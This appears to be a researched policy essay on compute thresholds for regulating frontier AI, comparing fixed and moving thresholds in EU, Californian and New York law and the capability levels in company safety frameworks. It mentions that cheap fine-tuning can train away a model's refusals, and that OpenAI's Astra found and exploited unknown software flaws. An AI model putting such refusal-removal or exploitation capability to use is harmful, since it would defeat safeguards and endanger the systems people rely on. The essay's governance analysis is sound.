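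Neither forecast is a count of the models that the laws will cover. The database omits obscure or unpublished models. At the time of Epoch AI's report, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them met its criteria for notability. The gap should be smaller near the frontier, where a model is likely to attract attention. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later improved versions once if they share a main training run, so the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one, though a regulator might count them separately. On the other hand, the EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and might not apply to one that only generates images.

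Still, we should expect more models to pass a fixed threshold as training runs grow. Under Epoch AI's middle scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a model that was once the largest used only about 1% as much compute as the largest model three years later, but it remains above the threshold. The threshold is therefore becoming less useful for identifying frontier models. A long list may still be correct if the aim is to identify models that could cause serious harm, because training a larger model doesn't make an older one harmless.

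David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the first of these concerns in October 2026 about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. He predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Within days, new information appeared about the compute used for some leading models.

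### Frontier models that used less than 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. They included some that advanced the frontier of capability, and in many cases they used considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability. (The disclosure appears in an article mainly about a different measure, how well models predict text.)

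In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points to a later clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main run. Without this clarification, one could suspect that the missing operations had moved to a later stage of training.

The disclosure undermines a common defence of fixed thresholds, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less compute than the threshold. Defenders knew that better algorithms would let developers reproduce old abilities with less compute. But they expected frontier developers to combine those algorithms with ever larger training runs, which would keep the best models above the threshold.

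A worked example shows how quickly the required compute can fall. Suppose some ability takes 10^26 operations today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so after t years the same ability takes

10^26 / 6^t operations

The middle column of the table uses this rate. The last column uses an older estimate, cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

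| Years later | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, an ability that first needs just enough training compute to reach California's threshold will need less than the EU's after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes two and a half years. Both periods are short compared with the time legislation takes. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its duties for these models began in August 2025. In those 14 months, efficiency would have grown about 8-fold at the faster rate and 3-fold at the slower one.

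A fixed threshold can even cover the less capable of two models and exclude the more capable one. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations using methods that are two years old, while another uses current methods and 8 × 10^25 operations. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the second developer's are 36 times as efficient as the first's. The second model is then equivalent to a run of about 2.9 × 10^27 operations with the old methods, or 24 times the first model's compute. Yet only the first model exceeds California's threshold.

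### How certain is the sixfold rate?

The sixfold rate is an estimate from the past performance of many models. According to Epoch AI, researchers compare the trend in capability with the compute each model used, then work out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. Nobody can observe the software's share directly. The choice of rate matters because, in the table, the compute needed after three years differs more than 13-fold between the two.

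Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of a model for each piece of text. In an example with invented numbers, the design makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. If gains at the frontier are like this, developers lose part of the yearly improvement when they use it to make a run smaller. The ability that took 10^26 operations might then need more than 2.8 × 10^24 two years later.

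Kaplan's disclosure could push the estimate in the other direction. If researchers overestimated the compute used by recent models, they attributed too much progress to compute and too little to software. Suppose public estimates were accurate for older models but three times too high for models released two years later. An apparent 36-fold gain in efficiency over those two years, or sixfold a year, would really have been 108-fold, or more than tenfold a year. If the estimates had always been three times too high, the errors would cancel and the rate would remain sixfold a year. Kaplan did not publish the compute of each model, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

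The same error would affect the forecasts of how many models pass each threshold. Suppose, in an extreme case, that every public estimate were ten times too high. Models recorded at 10^26 would really have used 10^25, so the counts for 10^26 would apply to the EU's threshold of 10^25. Two models would have been above that threshold in April 2025, rather than 30, and the median forecast for 2028 would be 81 rather than 165. The actual error is probably much smaller and varies between companies. But the forecast growth in these counts still looks less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, at least in its timing.

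### What the disclosure implies for each law

In California, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the statute counts them, isn't a "frontier model", however capable it is. Its developer may still be covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, one model above the threshold. But many of the duties apply to specific models. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A covered company could therefore release a highly capable model below the threshold without having to publish one. A company whose models all stay below the threshold would be outside the law altogether.

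The disclosure does not identify which of Anthropic's models, if any, are in that position. Kaplan wrote about "most" of the released models without listing them. The figure covers only released models, while California's definition includes models that a company has trained and kept for internal use. A company's own total may also differ from the legal one. For instance, if an upgraded model started from an earlier model, the legal total would include the operations used to train the earlier one.

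The number format used in training can also affect whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. AI chips can do the same kind of arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and older chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, as the forum user Vladimir_Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN. A training run that takes 6 × 10^25 operations in the 16-bit format could take 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, if the same chips ran at full speed for the same time in the 8-bit format. The statute refers to "integer or floating-point operations" and does not adjust for precision.

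New York's threshold is also 10^26, so the disclosure implies that in both states a model can be at the frontier of capability and still fall below the threshold. But whether a model near the threshold exceeds it depends on what compute each state counts.

The disclosure reveals much less about the EU's threshold. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold but have eight times the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, while one that used 8 × 10^24 would be below both. Both models used "fewer than 10^26" operations, so there is no reason to conclude that any of Anthropic's frontier models fell outside the EU's presumption. Even if one did, the Commission could still designate it.

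The disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the proposed federal threshold of 10^25, not a hundred times. The largest training runs may still be near 10^27, but raising the federal threshold to just below that level to protect smaller companies could exclude some of the models that legislators most want to cover.

### Is a rough first filter good enough?

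Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute was only meant to be a first filter, followed by evaluations of the models' abilities. Evaluations can't replace the filter, because evaluators can test a model only after it has been trained, and they need to know which models to test.

This reply deals well with the growing number of models above the threshold. If 165 models pass the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, evaluators can find that many of them pose little risk and relieve their developers of the heavier duties. The median forecast implies an average of about 37 additional models a year between April 2025 and the end of 2028, a substantial workload that a well-staffed agency could manage. But the reply works only if the second stage exists and the first-stage duties are light. California's transparency report is a lighter duty than the EU's requirements for evaluation, risk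 reduction and security. Heim and Koessler accept some precautionary safeguards at the first stage, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

The reply does much less for missed capability, because models that the compute filter misses are never evaluated. The real detection rates are unknown, but as an invented example, if the threshold selects 80% of the dangerous models and evaluations identify 90% of those, the whole process finds 72%. Perfect evaluations would raise that only to 80%. When frontier models start to appear below the threshold, the first stage selects a smaller share of the dangerous models, and better evaluations can't find the ones it misses.

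backslashN sees a similar problem for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would make improvements in algorithms public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller and unmonitored clusters may be enough. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. The strongest models may still need more than 10^26 operations, and the disclosure is consistent with that.

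Lowering the threshold would capture more of the capable models trained with less compute, but regulators would also have to examine many models with no unusual abilities. If California had used a threshold of 10^25 operations in April 2025, about 30 public models would have been above it instead of two. At 10^23, there would have been over 300. To keep up with an ability that once took 10^26 operations, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years at the sixfold rate. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models captured but miss more capable ones, so no single number of operations can correct both errors.

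A second criterion could catch some of the models that a compute threshold misses. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The EU's power to designate models works roughly this way, since the Commission could act on evidence that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations matches the best available. California's definition of a frontier model has no such exception. But evidence of capability usually comes after training, and the number of users is known only after release, so neither gives the early warning that made compute attractive.

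## Would compute thresholds that move with the largest models work better?

A compute threshold that moves with the largest models would give regulators a steadier caseload, but it would also release developers from their duties for models that had become no safer. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold, where "frontier" means the largest training run so far.

### A tenth of the largest run

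In the version that Kumar and Manning discuss most, the rule applies to every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If the largest run used 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If someone then trains a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25. They suggest that a regulator could set the threshold at the start of a three-month period and apply it to the models that companies train during that period.

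The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will pass one threshold that moves with the largest training run from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number of new models passing a fixed threshold keeps growing each year. A stricter moving threshold, at about a third of the largest training run, gives 6 to 8 models a year, and a looser one, at about a thirtieth, gives 20 to 24.

The median is much steadier than the actual count is likely to be. For the factor of ten, the 90% intervals run from as few as 6 models to as many as 35. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, the medians were 12, 9, 9 and 9 models, but the actual counts were 7, 19, 16 and 11. All four counts fell inside the intervals, but this is weak support for the method because the intervals were so wide (5 to 34 for 2021).

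The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run depends heavily on how far ahead that run is. These models, including the largest, typically use about 90% of the compute used to train released models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46%, which left 44% for the others in that range. If each of them used a quarter as much as GPT-3, there would be about four. The largest run of 2024 used only about 10%, so the same assumption gives 32 others. These rough totals of 5 and 33 are close to the 7 models observed in 2020 and the forecast median of 31 for 2024. A regulator's caseload could therefore fall sharply just because one company trained a much larger model than the others.

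### Models that leave without becoming safer

Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that run used 10^26 operations. The threshold is then 10^25, so a small company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has to evaluate it and report incidents. When a rival trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25 and the small company's duties end, although its model is as dangerous as before. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's middle scenario, the small company's model would fall below the threshold after about five and a half months, when the largest run has doubled.

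A regulator could avoid this by classifying each model only once. Kumar and Manning's wording allows that, because it applies to models trained in the coming period. But another company could then train an identical model a year later and have no duties.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. The table starts with a largest training run of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^25, and assumes that each year the largest run grows 4.6-fold and efficiency improves sixfold. The last two columns show how many operations a model at the threshold would have needed with the starting year's methods, which is a rough measure of its ability.

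| Design | Bar after one year | Bar after two years | Ability at the bar after one year | Ability at the bar after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^25 | 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^27 |
| Lowered as algorithms improve | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

After one year, a model just below the moving threshold would be roughly equivalent to one trained with 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP using the previous year's methods. That is more than the previous year's largest run, which was well above the threshold at the time. Even if efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, the equivalent would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, still slightly more than that run.

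Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that a relative threshold could already leave out important models. If the largest training runs use about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks's estimate implies, a relative threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 might still cover them.

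The largest models are often the least understood, and regulators may learn from the first models of a given size that later ones need less attention. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to raise a compute threshold. They add that as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold will cover companies with fewer resources, for which the same duties are a heavier burden. But the first argument requires evidence that models near the old threshold pose little risk, which a rival's larger training run doesn't provide.

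### Secret runs and other companies' decisions

A threshold tied to the largest training run requires someone to know how much compute that run used, and companies often keep this secret. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and outsiders estimate that run at 10^27 operations when it really used 3 × 10^26. The threshold would be 10^26 instead of 3 × 10^25, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would wrongly fall below it.

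A regulator with confidential reports could do better. The EU already requires developers above its fixed threshold to report their estimated compute to two significant figures, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission could calculate a moving threshold from these reports, at least for models destined for the European market. However, if it published a threshold of exactly a tenth of the largest run's compute, anyone could multiply by ten to get the confidential figure. It would have to round the threshold or delay updating it.

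One company's run would also change the duties of all the others. Suppose ten companies have models between 1.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 when the largest run is 10^26. A single run of 5 × 10^26 by an eleventh company would put all ten below the bar. The eleventh company's own smaller models would drop out too, so a large developer could reduce its obligations by training one very large model. (It is hard to imagine anyone paying for such a run just to save paperwork, but a company that wanted the model anyway would get the exemption free.)

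Companies also need to know their duties before they commit money to a training run. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will pass the threshold. A company can predict from its own plans whether it will pass a fixed threshold, but if the threshold moved with the largest models, it would also have to guess how much compute its rivals will use.

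This objection is weaker than it looks. The largest training run so far can never get smaller, so the threshold can only rise. A company that starts below it will stay below it unless its own plans change. A company that starts above it may find that it prepared for duties it no longer has, which is wasteful but doesn't put it in breach of the law. The exception would be if regulators had set the threshold from public guesses and then learned that the guesses were three times too high. They would have to lower it, and some companies would acquire duties they could not have foreseen.

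### The moving definition in the EU's law

The EU's law already contains a relative standard, because its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and that it does not take the definition to mean "a fixed level of capabilities".

In practice, the definition mainly lets a developer whose model passes 10^25 argue that the model doesn't belong in the class, by submitting evidence, such as benchmark results, that it isn't among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, along with anything else that affects its capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards aren't grounds for removing a model from the class, because the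 Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Two identical models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore be classified differently if their developers notified the Commission two years apart. The earlier model wouldn't leave the class automatically when better ones appeared, but the later model's developer might never have the duties, even though both models pose the same danger.

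The definition can also include models below the fixed threshold, but the duty to notify depends on compute until the Commission adopts other criteria. The developer of a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would not have to report it, so the Commission would have to learn about it some other way.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how close to the best a model must be to count as "most advanced". *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a way to measure this. The study, part of a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* prepared for the Commission's research centre, starts with models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical method, can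 condense the results into one or a few overall scores. A regulator could then compare a new model's score with the best. It would still have to choose how close the score must be, and that choice would determine how many models qualify.

Such a score may also come late. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

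### A third of the original model's compute

The EU uses a different kind of relative threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified version if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^25.

The European Commission chose a fraction because the same modification costs more on a larger model. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the amount of training data. If a model has N parameters, its developer trained it on D units of data and another company adds d units, then

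modification compute / original compute = (N × d) / (N × D) = d / D

Under this approximation, the size of the model cancels out, so a company exceeds the one-third threshold if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If the original developer used 12 trillion words, the threshold is 4 trillion words, whatever the model's size.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed number instead. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, a model covered by the bill would have counted as a distinct model once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the training compute of a 10^26-operation model, close to the EU's fraction, but only 3% for a 10^27-operation model, so the fixed rule would have applied to proportionally smaller changes as models grew.

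The one-third rule avoids the main problem with a frontier-connected threshold because its reference point, the original model's training compute, is fixed. Rivals can't change it, just as they can't change the 2021 task times in a fixed-date baseline. But the modifier may not know the figure. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission replaces it with the legal threshold for the original model's class. For a model in the high-risk class, the modifier's threshold is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model trained with 9 × 10^25. If the company knows the original figure, it is far below its threshold of 3 × 10^25. If the original developer has kept the figure secret and the company can't estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24, and the company exceeds it and has a provider's duties.

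Few companies currently reach the threshold of one third of the original compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. When Heim and Koessler looked at fine-tuning in 2024, the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, used about 14% of the original compute. The rule suits its purpose of identifying modifications big enough to produce what is effectively a new model. It is much less suitable for finding dangerous modifications, since a company that used 1% of the original compute to train away a model's refusals would fall far below the threshold.

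### An exemption tied to the best open model

The American AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights (learned values) of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights. The restriction started at 10^26 operations, and Kumar and Manning note that the Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority to adjust that number. A relative exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

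Suppose, for simplicity, that power is measured in training compute. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations needs an export licence when the most powerful open model used 5 × 10^25. If a company anywhere in the world then publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26, the closed model no longer needs a licence.

This exemption has a better justification than a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run. Restricting a model would achieve little if foreign users can already get a stronger published one, but a secret or closed run is no evidence of what they can get. The published model doesn't make the closed one any safer, though, and a model that is weaker overall may be stronger in one dangerous field. A specialized biology model with modest general ability could qualify for the exemption while offering help that the open model can't.

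### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Companies have also used relative thresholds to decide when to test. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full set of dangerous-capability tests. It required the full set again if the model had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

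Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. A model trained with twice the raw compute and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute and would trigger the tests. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Anthropic had no precise measure for improvements after training either, so it used elapsed time for those.

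Because the fourfold increase was measured from the last fully tested model, a series of smaller increases could together trigger the tests. Suppose a company fully tests a model and then releases three more, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. The three releases have 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9 times the effective compute of the tested model, so the third triggers the tests.

The six-month condition probably mattered at least as much as the compute condition, because if effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months. A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic promised only to make this check "routinely" and argued for a full assessment at least every six months.

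Anthropic's later policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies more on elapsed time. It took effect in July and commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. This condition is still relative, but it depends on the company's judgement instead of a number.

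A relative trigger does little harm here because it only determined when to test. The tests then checked whether the model had specific abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and that standard did not rise when the company's previous model improved. But under a legal threshold that moves with the largest models, a company may never have to test a model that falls below it.

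### Revising a fixed number

Regulators can also keep a fixed number and revise it from time to time. Companies can plan around a published number, and officials can lower it as well as raise it. A formula based on the largest training run so far can only raise the threshold.

The EU's law lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The stated purpose is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve. That could justify raising the number so that it still identifies the most advanced models, or lowering it so that it still corresponds to the same level of ability.

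By April 2026 the Commission had not used this power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, reported that the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and had given lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

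California's updating clause is weaker, because the Department of Technology's advice has no effect unless the legislature adopts it. By early December 2026 the clause had not changed anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 standard as meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, but the threshold in California's definition does not rise automatically.

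Regularly revising a fixed threshold could do most of what a moving threshold does to limit regulators' caseload. Suppose there are 15 new models a year in every tenfold range of compute, and officials reset the threshold to a tenth of the largest run at each revision. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the yearly number of new models above the threshold would rise from 15 to about 25 just before an annual revision, or to about 35 if officials revise it every two years. But officials have to act on time. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission's hesitation to revise it suggests that giving officials the power to revise is much less reliable than requiring them to do so by a certain date.

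### Limited staff and fixed dangers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. The differences between Kumar and Manning's year-end medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If the unit stayed the same size, it would have fewer than one person for each new model in 2028. With a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, it would have more than two people for each new model that year, or about one if the number of models reached the top of the forecast interval.

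A regulator that can examine only about 15 models a year could reasonably choose them using a threshold that moves with the largest models, although compute alone would miss capable models from smaller training runs. For a danger that doesn't depend on how a model compares with the largest ones, such as usable instructions for a lethal pathogen, the threshold should be tied to the ability itself. If regulators keep lowering a compute threshold so that it still works as an early filter for that ability, they will need more staff or cheaper tests to examine the additional models.

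A regulator can use both kinds of threshold, an absolute one to assign duties and a relative one to set the order of inspection. Every model above a fixed or falling compute threshold would keep its basic duties, such as notification, incident reporting and security, while officials would examine the models nearest the frontier first. If a rival trained a larger model, the company with the 2 × 10^25 model would move down the inspection queue but would still have to report incidents.

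## How fixed are the capability levels in company safety frameworks?

The capability levels in company safety frameworks are more fixed than a threshold tied to the largest training run. They describe dangerous abilities, and several compare a model's help with what people could do in a named past year, so newer models don't automatically raise the threshold. But the companies decide how to test for each ability, how sure they need to be, and when to rewrite the description, and they have changed all of these as their models improved.

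### Levels for chemical and biological weapons

The table compares the levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI still applied its 2025 framework in September 2026.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
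| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a threat without human involvement | Not stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Doing without the world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
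| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Groups with low to medium resources | Attacks causing significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections at its lower threshold and extend them to more uses at the higher one. Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk at both of its levels. At the critical level, it adds a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

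OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels mainly by what a model lets somebody do, whereas Google DeepMind's critical level also depends on expected harm. In simplified form,

added expected harm = number of attempts × added chance of success × harm per success

If a model raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 1% to 3%, it adds on average 0.2 successful attacks over ten attempts and one over fifty. The same model could therefore exceed a limit on expected harm just because more people tried to misuse it. Google DeepMind's "reference scenarios" prevent this if they hold the number and kind of attackers fixed.

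### The relative words in the definitions

The word "help" always implies comparison with a baseline, and the frameworks differ in how clearly they state it. OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline in its High level for biology and chemistry. Its High level for AI that speeds up AI research uses researchers' 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind sets a baseline without generative AI for all its misuse levels in one footnote. Anthropic gives a 2023 baseline in a footnote to its novel-weapons threshold, but it doesn't specify one for the "significant" help in its non-novel threshold.

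These baselines differ. The tools available in 2021 include GPT-3, which would not exist in a world without generative AI. The best models of 2023 include GPT-4, so help that GPT-4 could give doesn't count towards Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. A world without generative AI also isn't tied to a particular year, so its laboratory equipment and ordinary software could keep improving, while the tools of 2021 stay the same.

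OpenAI also uses 2021 when it decides which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people without frontier AI could not cause the same outcome using existing tools, for example those available in 2021. If OpenAI gave no example year, someone in 2028 could count the frontier models of 2023 as existing tools.

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels don't name a year. A model is at High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI has put several successive models at High, so it evidently doesn't read this definition literally. On a literal reading, only the first such model could qualify, because the bottlenecks would no longer exist when the second arrived.

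A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many "hardened" critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets. If defenders use AI to improve their systems, a target that counted as hardened in 2025 may no longer count as hardened in 2028, and models will then have to do more to reach the level. This shift is defensible because the danger depends on how strong the defences are.

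### Why the year matters

Suppose researchers measure the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with each generation of tools, and a model reaches the threshold if it raises that share by at least 25 percentage points.

| Tools | Novices who succeed | Gain over the tools of 2021 | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, no chatbot | 10% | – | – |
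| Model of 2023 | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Model of 2024 | 29% | 19 points | 9 points |
| Model of 2025 | 37% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Model of 2026 | 44% | 34 points | 7 points |

The 2025 model reaches the threshold when compared with the 2021 baseline. If a developer instead compares each model with its predecessor, none reaches the threshold, and the measured help shrinks from 10 points to 7 while the share of novices who succeed more than doubles. A developer measuring this way could go from a harmless model to a very dangerous one in small steps without reaching the threshold.

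The choice of baseline year also matters. Compared with the 2023 model, the 2026 model adds 24 points and just misses the threshold. A later baseline isn't necessarily worse, because a company could set a lower threshold to go with it, but the same number of points would correspond to a different level of capability.

The 2021 baseline also gets harder to reconstruct over time, because the comparison group has to work without newer AI. Volunteers recruited in 2026 may have spent years learning from chatbots, and a search engine may show them AI-written answers. If this exposure raised the comparison group's success rate from 10% to 14%, the measured gain from the 2025 model would fall from 27 points to 23, below the threshold.

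### What OpenAI's biology tests compare

Much of OpenAI's published testing for High in biology doesn't use the 2021 baseline. OpenAI reasons that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory knowledge, so it tests whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems as well as experts can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for Astra, which the company released in September 2026:

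| Test | Indicative cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Three of the four cutoffs are at about the 80th percentile of a group of experts. The fourth, for unwritten knowledge, is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer. OpenAI has turned these percentiles into fixed scores, much as the College Board froze its 1941 reference group, so the cutoffs would change only if OpenAI tested more experts. The groups are small enough that a few more experts could change them. The cutoff for unpublished procedures comes from 12 people, so it is close to the third-best score.

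OpenAI counts refusals as successes because it trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and a model that refuses may know the answer. Astra passes three of the four cutoffs with this adjustment, but only two without it. On the 60-question test of unwritten knowledge, its score is equivalent to 38 correct answers before the adjustment and 54 after. The 16 added answers are refusals or deliberately incomplete answers.

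Crediting refusals gives a cautious upper bound on capability, but it makes the trend in scores misleading because a model can appear more capable simply by refusing more often. Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

These results don't directly show how much more a novice could do with Astra than with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also draws on earlier laboratory studies, outside testing and testers' attempts to elicit dangerous help, and it acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. It therefore describes the High classification in biology as precautionary.

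### From o3 to Astra

OpenAI's classifications rose from below High in every category to Critical in one of them in less than a year and a half.

| Date | Classification |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The reasoning model o3 is below High in every category |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's models are approaching High in biology |
| Later in 2025 | High in biology |
| February 2026 | First model treated as High in cybersecurity |
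| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 3, 2026 | Astra's release: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology, below High in AI self-improvement |

The evidence for the last cybersecurity classification is stronger than that in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had encountered some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

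It still takes judgement to decide whether this shows an ability to attack "many" critical systems, as the definition requires, and how far a test of one piece of software represents others. The newer test also illustrates a general problem with fixed levels. An "unknown" flaw becomes known once somebody publishes it, so OpenAI has to keep replacing the questions to measure the same ability.

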